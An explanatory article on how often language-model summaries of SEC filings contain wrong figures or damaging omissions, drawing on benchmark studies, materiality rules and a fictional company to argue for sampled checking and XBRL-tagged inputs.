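# Detecting rare silent errors in language model summaries of financial filings

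## Filings, summaries and errors that give no sign

Public companies in the United States must regularly file reports on their business and finances with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. These filings are long and full of numbers, and many readers now start from a summary written by a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Most statements in these summaries match the filing, but a few do not. A wrong figure looks just like a correct one, with the same sort of wording around it and the same number of decimal places.

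A silent error is a wrong or misleading statement, or a damaging omission, that the summary gives no sign of. Such errors are harder to find when they are rare, because a reader who has checked thirty statements and found them all correct has little reason to check the next one.

### What companies file

SEC rules set the order of topics in the annual report, Form 10-K. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, from the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, explains them. Item 1 describes the business, Item 1A lists the main risks, and Item 3 covers significant lawsuits. Item 7, "Management's Discussion and Analysis" (MD&A), is management's own account of the year, including known trends and material changes from the year before. Item 8 contains the financial statements and the notes that explain them. An independent accountant audits these statements. The chief executive and chief financial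 officer must certify the whole 10-K as accurate and complete, but their certification does not cover a summary that an outsider's model produces. The law forbids companies to make materially false statements in the 10-K or to omit material information needed to keep it from being misleading.

Companies also file a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting them file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead, according to the press release *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (Newsfile, 2026). The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Wharton professors criticized it in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026).

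Investors usually learn the results before either form appears. Many companies announce them in a press release, called the earnings release, and attach it to a Form 8-K, the form for current events. Soon afterwards, executives discuss the results with analysts on a conference call, known as the earnings call, and often give guidance on future performance. The same SEC office notes in *How to Read an 8-K* that the figures in the 8-K typically summarize the full statements, which follow in the 10-Q or 10-K. A model that summarizes an earnings release is therefore usually working from figures that are already a summary.

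### Who summarizes them, and how

Summarizing is the leading use of generative AI at US brokerage firms, according to FINRA, which oversees them under the SEC. FINRA's category, "Summarization and Information Extraction", covers condensing any large volume of text, not only filings. Some brokers also give the summaries to customers. Interactive Brokers added AI-generated earnings summaries to its trading platform in the third quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Interactive Brokers Adds AI Search and Earnings Summaries*). Professional analysts have had such tools for longer, as the data vendor FactSet built generative AI into its products in 2023 (Klement, 2026, *The upside of AI for investment analysis*). *AI investing survey 2026* (SoFi, 2026) found that 75% of private investors use AI for investment decisions. SoFi is a financial company, and its figure covers every use of AI in investing, not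 only summaries.

The simplest way to summarize a filing is to give a language model its text with an instruction such as "summarize this report". The software splits the text into tokens, which are short pieces of words and numbers. The model then generates the summary one token at a time, each time computing which tokens are likely to come next given the filing, the instruction and the summary so far. No step looks up a figure in a database or compares the finished sentence with the source unless a developer adds one.

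Tables are difficult for this process because the model receives them as a run of text, in which the words "in thousands" and the year heading may be hundreds of tokens away from the number they apply to. The model has to connect these pieces correctly to report the figure with the right size, year and name.

Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, gave five commercial models the MD&A sections of 1,000 randomly chosen 10-Ks to summarize. An average section held about 17,000 words and 480 numbers. The summaries from the three stronger models (two versions of Claude, and GPT-4) averaged between 220 and 420 words and between 6 and 12 numbers, so they left out roughly 98 or 99 of every hundred numbers. Between 31% and 42% of the summary sentences nearly copied a single sentence in the filing, and another 9% to 15% merged two. The models reworded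 the rest more freely. More than half of the numbers in the filings appeared only in tables, but such numbers made up less than a tenth of those in the summaries.

The summaries contained some numbers that appeared nowhere in the source, about 2.8 per summary for Claude 2.1. The researchers examined the unmatched numbers from Claude 2.0 and traced 86% to simple operations such as rounding, subtracting or calculating a growth rate. Good summaries do contain new numbers, so a reader cannot treat a figure as false merely because it does not appear in the filing.

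GPT-4 also favored the start of the section, taking more than 60% of the material it copied from the first fifth. This could have been reasonable, since an MD&A often opens with an overview, so the researchers shuffled the paragraphs and ran the models again. Claude then drew evenly on the whole shuffled text, which suggests that it had been selecting passages for their content, while GPT-4 still favored whatever came first. The weakest models could not fit the whole section, and the researchers had to cut an average of 12,656 words from each one for GPT-3.5. All of these models date from 2023 and newer ones accept far longer inputs, so the percentages are out of date, but any summary still has to leave out nearly everything in the filing.

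Other systems split up the work. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the documents for relevant passages and gives only those to the model. Ziółko and Dobrzeniewski (2026), in *Augmenting Fundamental Analysis with Large Language Models*, used this kind of method to produce briefs on nine companies from SEC documents and economic data, and sent the briefs to nine individual investors. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) describes two other designs. In one, a model summarizes parts of an earnings call and then condenses those summaries. In the other, a model answers 27 fixed questions about each 10-K. Each extra stage can also lose information. The model never sees a passage that the search misses, and it can't recover a qualifier in the second round of summarizing if the first round dropped it.

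### One company and seven errors

Wexcombe Packaging is a fictional maker of cardboard boxes. Its latest 10-K contains these results, in millions of dollars:

| | This year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,812.3 | 4,405.6 | +9.2% |
| Operating income | 577.5 | 616.8 | −6.4% |
| Operating margin | 12.0% | 14.0% | −2.0 points |
| One-off insurance recovery, included in operating income | 96.2 | none | |
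| Operating income without the recovery | 481.3 | 616.8 | −22.0% |
| Operating margin without the recovery | 10.0% | 14.0% | −4.0 points |

Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, and operating margin is operating income divided by revenue. The recovery is a single payment from an insurer. It counts toward this year's operating income under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the US accounting rules, but Wexcombe cannot expect another next year. The last two rows show "non-GAAP" figures, which a company may publish if it shows how they differ from the nearest GAAP figure. Investors decide how much weight to give them.

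A claim is one statement in a summary that a reader can check separately against the source. The table below gives one example of each kind of faulty claim. The last column shows whether an attentive reader could notice the fault without opening the filing.

| Error | Claim in the summary | Why it is wrong | Noticeable in the summary alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale (scale error) | "Revenue was $4.8 trillion." | The filing's tables are in thousands; the model treated them as millions | Yes, the figure is absurd |
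| Wrong period (period error) | "The operating margin was 14.0%." | This was last year's margin | Only if this year's revenue and operating income stand nearby |
| Wrong line item | "Net income was $577.5 million." | This is operating income, before interest and tax | No |
| Reversed direction | "Operating income rose 6.4%." | It fell 6.4% | Only if both years' figures stand nearby |
| Wrong calculation | "Revenue grew 8.5%." | The model divided the increase by this year's revenue instead of last year's | Only if both years' figures stand nearby |
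| Invented figure | "Capital spending will be $310 million next year." | The filing contains no such forecast | No |
| Omitted qualifier (an omission) | "The operating margin was 12.0%." | True, but $96.2 million of the income was a one-off | No |

Scale errors are harder to notice than the first row suggests. If a model reads the insurance recovery, listed as 96,200 in a table of thousands, as plain dollars, the summary will report $96,200 instead of $96.2 million. Readers won't find that figure absurd and will conclude that the recovery is too small to matter. If the model misreads every figure in a table by the same factor, the ratios between them stay the same, so a reader who recalculates the margin still gets 12.0% and is reassured.

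Real summaries contain similar errors. Cao and colleagues sorted the wrong numbers they found into fabricated numbers, arithmetic errors, rounding errors and "context mismatch", where a number from the filing is attached to the wrong item. In one summary, a company's net income was $39 million, up from $33 million, but neither figure had any source in the filing. In another, a company had $600 million in unsecured term loans, but the filing listed two such loans, of $300 million and $250 million, which total $550 million. The model had correctly converted the filing's figures from thousands but added them incorrectly.

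Context mismatch was the most frequent type of error in all three models that the researchers annotated. It includes figures attributed to the wrong period or the wrong line item, which are among the hardest errors to see because the number itself is genuine. The boundary of the category is unclear, though. The researchers' example is a claim that one product line "represented 89% of 2018 revenue", but the filing gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017, so the claim is incomplete at worst. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) reviewed errors by more recent systems and grouped them under time, unit, context and concept. Time and unit correspond to the first two rows of the table above.

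Researchers often use the word hallucination for content in a model's output that the source does not support, though some studies define it more broadly than others. Cao and colleagues counted a number as hallucinated if it was inconsistent with the filing or had no basis in it. By that definition, the last row of the table contains no hallucination, because 12.0% follows from the filing's figures.

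Knowing the company helps readers catch some of the remaining errors. An analyst who has followed Wexcombe for years would know that its net income could hardly be $577.5 million. But *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) warns that private investors may lack the expertise to detect subtle hallucinations or inconsistent numbers.

### When a small error matters

Many silent errors are harmless. If a summary gives Wexcombe's revenue growth as 9.3% instead of 9.2%, hardly anyone will make a different decision. Accountants and courts use a test called materiality to separate trivial errors from serious ones. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) treats an item as material if reasonable people would very likely think it important. Under the US Supreme Court's version, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total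 mix" of available information.

The SEC's staff wrote the bulletin against a habit. Companies and auditors had come to treat any misstatement under 5% as immaterial unless something egregious, such as self-dealing by management, lay behind it. The bulletin's example is a company whose net income is 4% too high and whose management and auditor therefore let the matter rest. The staff accepted a percentage as a first step but held that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small misstatement may well be material, in the staff's view, if it:

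- masks a change in earnings or another trend
- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- turns a loss into income, or the reverse
- concerns a part of the business that management has called important
- affects compliance with regulations or loan terms
- increases management's pay

The bulletin sets out staff views, which are not SEC rules, and deals with companies' financial statements and audits, but its reasoning also applies to summaries. Suppose analysts had expected operating income of $580 million from Wexcombe. The company earned $577.5 million, so it missed. A summary with one wrong digit, $587.5 million, is off by only 1.7%, but it turns the miss into a success. The staff also asked whether a misstated item is an estimate or can be measured precisely. A figure that a model has copied from a printed table is not an estimate, so imprecision can't excuse an error in it.

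Omitting the insurance recovery does more damage, though it introduces no wrong digits. The recovery was a one-off payment that made up a sixth of operating income. A reader who does not know about it sees that the margin fell by two points, but not that it would have fallen by four without the payment. The omission masks a trend, which is one of the circumstances the staff listed.

Errors do not cancel out. According to SEC staff, if a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its statements are still materially misleading even though its earnings are right. Likewise, a summary with one figure too high and another too low has two errors.

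### Five hundred summaries

Suppose a broker produces 500 summaries in one earnings season, each with 40 claims, and 99.8% of the claims are right. The prevalence of errors, meaning their share of all claims, is then 0.2%, so the broker should expect 40 errors among the 20,000 claims.

How many summaries do they affect? If errors are independent, so that one wrong claim makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 40 claims in a summary are right is 0.998 multiplied by itself 40 times, or 92.3%. The chance of at least one error is the remainder:

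1 − 0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 7.7%

About 38 of the 500 summaries therefore contain an error. To bring the share of summaries with an error below 1%, the broker would need about 99.975% of claims to be right, which means roughly one error in 4,000 claims.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. One misread table heading can make every figure taken from that table wrong, and the 40 errors would then fall in fewer summaries. The investment memos that Luo and colleagues tested show signs of this clustering. Between 1.17% and 1.77% of the claims conflicted with official sources, and 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. The memos averaged about 54 claims each, so independent errors at those rates would have affected roughly 47% to 62% of them. Clustering would explain the gap, though differences in memo length could account for part of it.

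Finding the errors is slow work for the broker. A reviewer who checks every claim in twelve complete summaries will check 480 claims and find, on average, slightly less than one error. The 99.8% accuracy figure also counts a growth rate that is off by a tenth of a point the same as a miss that reads as a success. It excludes omissions, because accuracy is the share of a summary's claims that are correct. A summary could get all 40 of its claims about Wexcombe right, for an accuracy of 100%, and never mention the insurance recovery.

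## How often models misreport filings, and what the averages hide

The broker's 99.8% accuracy was an assumption. Researchers have mostly measured error rates higher than the 0.2% this implies, and their results vary widely. In one study, about 4% of the numbers in a model's summaries were wrong, while in another test a model failed on 81% of the questions. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked the models to do and what they counted as an error.

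### Answering, extracting and summarizing

In question answering, a user asks for a particular fact and the model supplies it. In extraction, the model fills in a fixed list of fields, such as "operating income, this year". In summarization, the model selects which facts to mention.

An analyst reading Wexcombe's 10-K might ask for the operating margin without one-off items. The model must then find the insurance recovery, subtract it from operating income and divide by revenue, and an answer of 12.0% is wrong. An extraction program might ask only for operating income, which the model can copy from the table. A summary can leave out both figures, and then neither can count as a wrong number. A model may therefore have a low error rate in summaries partly because it leaves out the difficult figures.

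The rates also have different denominators. Question tests measure errors per question and extraction tests per field, while summarization studies may measure them per number, per claim or per summary. For example, the broker's 0.2% of claims and 7.7% of summaries describe the same output. Refusals further complicate the comparison, because a model that replies that it cannot find the answer has failed the question but hasn't made a silent error, since the user can see the failure.

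For these reasons nobody can take an error rate from a question test and apply it to summaries.

### The first measurements

*FinanceBench* (2023) consists of questions about companies' 10-Ks, 10-Qs and 8-Ks. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, using retrieval-augmented generation, answered incorrectly or refused to answer 81% of the questions. That figure doesn't separate silent errors from visible refusals, or the model's mistakes from errors in retrieving passages.

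The 2024 study by Cao and colleagues measured errors in summaries directly. For each of three models, the lead author took the summaries of 20 randomly chosen reports and traced every number back to the filing. The lead author collected all the sentences in the report that contained the same value in any format and, if none fitted, searched the whole report. The share of wrong numbers was 6.48% for Claude 2.0, 3.97% for Claude 2.1 and 5.74% for GPT-4.

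The models made different kinds of errors. GPT-4 fabricated no numbers and made no arithmetic errors, which the researchers attributed to its tendency to copy figures directly. Claude 2.0 calculated more, and 1.21% of its numbers had arithmetic errors. Context mismatches affected 3.28% of GPT-4's numbers and 1.59% of Claude 2.1's.

The samples are small and had a single annotator. GPT-4's percentages imply that it used only about 120 numbers in 20 summaries and made roughly seven errors, too few to rank it against the other models. The rates for the separate error types add up to the stated total only for Claude 2.1.

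Even if these error rates are accurate, a model with a higher rate can give readers fewer wrong figures by using fewer numbers. GPT-4 had a higher error rate than Claude 2.1 but used about half as many numbers. Multiplying each model's error rate by its average count of numbers per summary gives about one wrong number for every three GPT-4 summaries and nearly one for every two from Claude 2.1.

The researchers also tried a longer instruction with step-by-step guidance and a rule against fabricating numbers. In a sample of ten summaries per model, GPT-4 made far fewer errors with this instruction, but Claude 2.1 did not.

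### Hidden numbers and analysts' questions

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on thousands of figures without having to write an answer key. They took sentences from the MD&A sections of filings by 453 large US companies, hid a number in each, and asked the models to restore it from the filing's tables and the neighboring sentences. The hidden number served as the correct answer. A model had to get both the value and the unit right, though the researchers allowed for rounding.

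Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of the 2,406 hidden numbers, compared with 91.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude's lead is uncertain because its published scores for each type of number average only about 92%.

Some of the remaining errors may also come from flaws in the test. The researchers kept a number only if three models agreed that the tables and text were enough to work it out. In a pilot, human experts rejected 11 (3.8%) of the 287 numbers that all three models had accepted. If the main test contains a similar share of unanswerable items, they could account for much of the best models' error rate. They can't account for all of it, because the best model still missed 5% of the 300 numbers that the experts had approved.

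Weaker models often found the right digits but gave them the wrong scale. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B restored only 37.0% of the numbers. It would have reached 57.7% if the researchers had ignored scale errors, so about a third of its failures were scale errors.

Stronger models made mistakes that are harder to notice. In one filing, a real estate fund acquired 90% of a venture that bought a shopping center for $62.1 million. The fund paid $20.2 million because a mortgage covered much of the price. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the purchase price and would not look odd to a reader.

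A model summarizing this filing could have copied the $20.2 million from it. *FAITH* is therefore most informative about summaries that contain newly calculated figures, such as margins and growth rates.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, tested work closer to that of an analyst. They asked 17 models 7,500 questions based on filings by 43 companies from 2020 to 2025. A third of the questions concern a single passage, a third compare several companies and a third follow one company over several years. The models were given the relevant passages and did not have to search for them.

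The researchers graded each answer as correct, partial, incorrect or a failure. A partial answer contains no factual error but lacks key information, an incorrect one contains an error or contradiction, and a failure is empty or off the point. Only fully correct answers count toward accuracy. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which could also search the web, show why the difference matters:

| Questions about | GPT-5 correct | GPT-5 partial | GPT-5 incorrect | Human experts incorrect |
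|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 43.0% | 41.4% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| Several companies | 43.6% | 27.3% | 28.6% | 2.5% |
| One company over several years | 43.5% | 31.6% | 23.7% | 1.6% |

GPT-5's accuracy is almost the same in every row, but its share of incorrect answers nearly doubles between the first row and the second. Judged by accuracy alone, comparing companies would look as safe as reading one passage. The partial answers also matter for summaries, because an answer that is true but lacks a key fact resembles an omission.

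Most of the other models did much worse on the harder questions. Average accuracy across all 17 models fell from 28.8% on single passages to 10.1% on company comparisons and 14.4% on questions about several years. (The paper's abstract gives the two declines in the wrong order.) In one period error, a model tracking a company's revenue by region gave the correct shares, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years.

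Three language models graded the answers, including GPT-5, which helped grade its own. A language model also wrote the questions, though people checked each one. The human experts answered between 83% and 92% of the questions correctly, so impossible questions don't explain the models' low scores.

In a smaller trial with 500 questions of each type, the models had to rely on passages found by a search program. GPT-5 answered at most 26.2% of the single-passage questions correctly. The researchers attributed most of the decline to the search, which is a reason to read the 81% from *FinanceBench* cautiously.

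### What one average can hide

The results for GPT-4.1 from Zhang and colleagues show how a rare but difficult type of figure can disappear in an average:

| How the hidden number arises | Numbers tested | GPT-4.1's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from one table cell | 1,606 | 8.9% |
| Calculated from one item, for example growth over a year | 635 | 9.6% |
| Calculated from two items, for example a margin | 135 | 22.2% |
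| Calculated from three or more items | 10 | 70.0% |
| All numbers | 2,406 | 10.8% |

(Twenty numbers have no type, presumably because no model restored them.)

GPT-4.1 got more than a fifth of the two-item calculations wrong, twice its overall rate. These calculations include margins, which investors follow closely, but they make up only about 6% of the numbers tested. Getting every one of them wrong would have raised GPT-4.1's overall error rate only from 10.8% to about 15%. The last row has too few numbers for a reliable rate.

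An average over different tasks can mislead in the same way. Fin-R1, a model adapted for finance, had the highest score on the single-passage questions in *Fin-RATE* (57.5%) but scored 3.3% on company comparisons. A buyer who saw only the first result would pick the wrong model for comparing competitors.

Error rates may also differ between companies. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, gave GPT-4 Turbo 7,114 earnings press releases from 1,000 companies and asked it to predict each company's earnings per share for the following year. The study shows that a model can perform unevenly across companies, but it does not give an error rate for summaries, because a forecast can be wrong even if the model has read every figure correctly.

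The researchers measured each forecast's distance from the actual result as a percentage of the share price. The median error was 2.5% and the mean 7.6%, so a minority of very bad forecasts pulled up the mean. Errors were two to three times larger for small companies than for large ones. Small companies' earnings are harder for anyone to predict, but GPT-4 Turbo also fell further behind professional analysts on small companies than on large ones, so that difficulty doesn't fully explain the larger errors. The researchers suggest that training data includes more material about large companies.

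If summaries show the same pattern, published error rates may be too low for small companies. All the companies in *FAITH* belong to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Fewer analysts also follow small companies, so fewer people are likely to notice a wrong figure.

GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was a poor warning of errors. It rated its certainty in each forecast from 0 to 1, and higher ratings tended to go with signs of better analysis. But its confidence did not fall when its forecasts became less accurate for releases published after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ended.

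### Figures that a model has memorized

Companies that fine-tune a model for finance may raise its error rate without noticing. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it write like an analyst. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) examines how this training affects a model's tendency to invent figures.

The researchers started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained one variant on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, and another on those examples plus about 500 questions and answers on financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises. The original model and both variants then summarized the same 240 short texts, 80 of which came from real 10-Ks. Half of the 240 texts contained no absolute amounts, so any dollar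 figure in their summaries had to be invented.

The researchers counted a summary as containing "overt" fabrication if it gave an amount of money, marked with a currency, that the source did not support. The rate was 5.4% for the original model and 82.5% for the variant trained only on financial writing. For the variant with the extra exercises, the abstract gives 98%, but the detailed results list 218 of 240 summaries, so the correct figure is 90.8%. These rates are shares of summaries with at least one invented amount, so they aren't comparable to the share of wrong numbers that Cao and colleagues measured.

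The reported 5.4% overstates the original model's fabrication rate. The detailed results list 15 flagged summaries, which would be 6.25%, but the researchers say 14 of these were false alarms, because the program that searched for fabrications flagged correct amounts written in a different format. That leaves one borderline case in 240 summaries, so fine-tuning did more damage than the headline figures show.

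The fine-tuned models had memorized typical phrases and amounts and inserted them regardless of the source text. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries from the variant trained on financial writing, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the variant with the extra exercises. One source text reported 142% growth in a company's data center revenue and gave no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142% figure. The variant trained on financial writing reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and a decline in operating income.

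Better arithmetic did not prevent models from inventing numbers. In a separate test with 50 calculations, a variant trained only on calculation exercises came within 1% of the right answer 32% of the time, while the original model never did. Yet the variant trained on both calculation exercises and financial writing fabricated the most. Li and Liu conclude that calculating correctly and not inventing numbers are separate abilities.

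To test whether the larger amount of training explained the difference, the researchers trained another variant on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its fabrication rate was 64.6%, lower than that of either other variant, so the amount of training does not seem to be the cause. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because this variant often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it less room to invent anything.

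The experiment does not represent the products investors use in 2026. The model is small and three years old, the training examples were few and uniform, and the typical test text was shorter than a paragraph. Commercial summaries usually come from much larger models with far broader training. The researchers accept that larger models may invent figures less often, but warn that the figures they do invent may be more plausible. They chose a model of around 7 billion parameters because companies often fine-tune models of that size.

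Those companies can't rely on test results from before a model was fine-tuned. Comparing summaries of unrelated companies may be a simple way to detect memorized amounts. A reader of one summary has no reason to doubt "USD 1011 million", but someone who compares 50 will see it repeatedly.

### Results for newer models

Most finance tests of the newest models involve harder work than summarizing. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tests them as agents that plan their own steps and use tools such as search. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* with 64.37%, after six months of what the company called significant improvement. In June, Gemini 3.5 Flash led *Finance Agent v2* with 57.86%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 56.31%. The two versions are different tests, so the lower scores do not mean that models got worse.

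The newer version gives partial credit. When Vals AI required perfect answers, every model scored below 46%. The models could handle simple retrieval but were unreliable on multi-step tasks that depended on precise numbers. By the end of August the best score had risen to 60.60%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for buyers of research software.

Building financial models in spreadsheets is harder still. Snorkel AI, which also publishes tests of AI models, measures this with 101 tasks written by experts. OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of them and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 passed 7.9%. Failing a spreadsheet task is weak evidence about whether the same model can copy a revenue figure correctly.

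Other researchers test whether models stay faithful to a source when they summarize general texts. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which used a language model to judge the outputs, gives hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.94%. A related paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), notes that automatic methods still struggle to identify hallucinations, so these rates include some mistakes by the judge. Vectara, the software company behind this work, has since introduced a harder test that includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Vectara keeps the test articles private, so models are less likely to have been trained on them.

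None of these tests measures what share of claims are wrong when a late-2026 model summarizes a filing. The closest figure is probably from Luo and colleagues, who found that between 1% and 2% of claims in investment memos were wrong.

### The argument from progress

If models keep improving, checking their summaries may become a waste of money. The cost of checking a claim stays roughly the same, while the benefit shrinks with the error rate. On average, a reviewer has to read 50 claims to find an error when 2% are wrong, but 5,000 when 0.02% are wrong, and most of the errors found at that lower rate will be trivial.

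There is good evidence that newer models make fewer errors. Of the 300 hidden numbers in *FAITH* that human experts had approved, the older Claude Haiku 3 missed 35.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 7.0%. Haiku 3 is also a smaller model, so its age does not explain the whole difference. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released much stronger models since then.

The broker needed no more than about one wrong claim in 4,000 to keep errors out of 99% of its summaries. If models now get around 1.5% of claims wrong, as in the investment memos, that rate would have to fall by a factor of 60. This would take between two and three more improvements as large as the one from Haiku 3 to Sonnet 4. Given how fast models have improved, it could happen within a few years.

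But a lower average does not guarantee fewer errors of every kind. In the FaithJudge results, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower hallucination rate than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.5 had the same rate as GPT-4.1. In *Fin-RATE*, GPT-5 answered questions comparing companies far better than most other models, yet more than a quarter of its answers still contained a factual error. Progress may also remove conspicuous errors first. Readers have reason to be careful with a summary that gives revenue in trillions, but they are less likely to notice a plausible error like the $55.9 million for the shopping center.

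People also use better models for more work. If the broker's error rate fell tenfold but it produced ten times as many summaries, its customers would receive as many errors as before. The customers might also ask for comparisons between companies or over several years, where models have made more mistakes than on single passages.

The strongest objection to ending checks as models improve is that nobody can know how far the error rate has fallen without checking. A broker that switches to a new model needs evidence that it makes fewer errors on the broker's own filings, including those of small companies. It needs new evidence after fine-tuning the model or changing the search program that feeds it. Even with better models, the broker would still need to check some claims, though it could check a sample instead of all of them and spend more of the effort on calculated figures and comparisons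 than on copied figures.

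## The case for reading tagged data instead of text

Supporters of XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) want to prevent errors at the input rather than check for them after a model has made them. In XBRL, each figure has a machine-readable tag that gives its meaning, period and unit. In 2009 the SEC adopted rules that require companies to tag their financial statements. If a program read the tagged figures, the model would not have to work out which heading belongs to which number.

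### Misreading as the main cause

The argument rests on the kinds of errors models make. The most common error in the summaries Cao and colleagues examined was a real number attached to the wrong item. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten open models small enough for a company to run on a single graphics card. Each model answered 1,000 questions about 90 recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs and had to quote the passage containing its figure.

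In the simplest setup, the models gave 944 wrong answers that came with a genuine quotation. The scale or unit was wrong in 57% of them, and in 30% the model had taken a figure from another column of the right line. Only 13% concerned the wrong item. When asked about a nine-month change in Bank of America's derivatives, one model answered −2,874, which is in the same row as the correct figure, 3,145. These percentages exclude answers with a faulty quotation, so they describe only the errors that are hard to catch.

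In *Beyond the Hype*, Turner (2025) argues that filings already contain the remedy in their tagged data. Turner is the chief executive of XBRL International, the organization behind the tagging format. When Turner asked an AI tool from Perplexity to break down Microsoft's current assets for March 2025, it gave figures from June 2024 and attributed them to the March 10-Q. The tags in that filing contain the correct dates, but the tool seemed to read only the displayed text and outside commentary.

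Turner also cites *FinTagging*, a test in which ten models had to match figures to the right entry among more than 10,000 official accounting definitions. The best models scored at most 17%. Picking one of 10,000 technical definitions is much harder than recognizing a revenue line, so a model that fails at the first may still do the second well. Turner therefore goes too far in concluding that models guess the meaning of a figure wrongly at least 83% of the time.

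Companies pay to tag their filings, and anyone, including a summarizing firm, can download the tagged data for free, according to the SEC staff's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026). In a 2018 survey of 139 companies, most of them probably larger ones, the median cost of tagging was $7,500 per 10-Q.

### The parts of a tagged figure

Wexcombe's income statement shows revenue of 4,812,300 in a table headed "in thousands". Under Inline XBRL, the version that the SEC has phased in since 2019, the company attaches the tag to the number on the page, so that people and programs can use the same document. A tagged figure is known as a fact. Wexcombe's revenue fact has these parts:

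| Part | Content of the tag | Where a reader of the page finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | "Revenues", from the official list of US accounting concepts | Row heading |
| Entity | Wexcombe's SEC identification number | Cover page |
| Period | First and last day of the fiscal year | Column heading |
| Unit | US dollars | Heading of the table |
| Value | 4,812,300 × 1,000 = 4,812,300,000 | The number, plus the words "in thousands" |
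| Sign | Positive | No parentheses or minus sign |
| Precision | Accurate to the nearest thousand | The words "in thousands" |

The official list of concepts, called a taxonomy, defines each concept and what a minus sign means for it. For example, negative operating income is a loss. The displayed page is less dependable for signs because companies display negative values inconsistently, so Nandula did not grade them. Precision matters when a program compares two versions of a figure, since $4,812.3 million and $4,812,300,000 agree if the tag is accurate only to the nearest thousand.

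Companies store the entity and period together as a "context", labeled with a short code such as "c-1". A context can also narrow a figure to one part of the business, so Wexcombe might report company-wide revenue under one context and revenue from Europe under another.

### From the tag to the summary

To summarize Wexcombe's results, a program requests the fact tagged with the revenue concept, Wexcombe's company number and this year's dates, with no region specified. It receives 4,812,300,000 dollars. A second request, with last year's dates, returns 4,405,600,000. The program passes both labeled figures to the language model, which writes, "Revenue rose 9.2% to $4.81 billion."

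The model receives tagged data instead of the table, so it cannot mix up the columns or miss the words "in thousands". It can still misplace the decimal point when it shortens the figure to billions. In a stricter design, the model writes the sentence with a blank for the figure, and the program fills it in. The digits and scale are then wrong only if the tag is wrong or the program requests the wrong fact.

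| Error | Effect of this stricter design |
|---|---|
| Wrong scale | Impossible if the tag is right |
| Wrong period | Impossible if the program requests the right dates |
| Wrong line item | Impossible if the program requests the right concept |
| Invented figure | Impossible for figures the program fills in, possible elsewhere in the text |
| Reversed direction | Still possible, since the model chooses the word "rose" or "fell" |
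| Wrong calculation | Still possible, unless the program also recomputes growth rates and margins |
| Omitted qualifier | Still possible |

Much therefore depends on requesting the right fact. Many systems give the model the tagged data and let it choose the fact, rather than using a program to select it.

### Five thousand annual reports

*Can AI be trusted with financial data?*, by Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos, tests how much tags help a model. The researchers asked a language model they had not trained for the task to extract 26 accounting metrics from a random sample of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. The model read plain text, HTML (the format of web pages) or XBRL. Lugo (2026), in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, gives the overall error rates, and Markelevich (2025) gives the breakdown. The row for other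 errors is the total minus the scale errors.

| Error rate | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Scale errors | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |
| Other errors | 10.08% | 9.94% | 9.08% |
| Metrics in the notes to the statements | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Metrics in the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |

Scale errors almost disappeared because XBRL data gives amounts in full dollars. Their decline accounts for nearly nine-tenths of XBRL's advantage over HTML. Other errors fell by less than one percentage point. The subtraction behind that last figure is approximate, since it combines two accounts published months apart and assumes each error counts only once. If it is roughly right, the model picked the wrong figure or line item almost as often with tags as without them.

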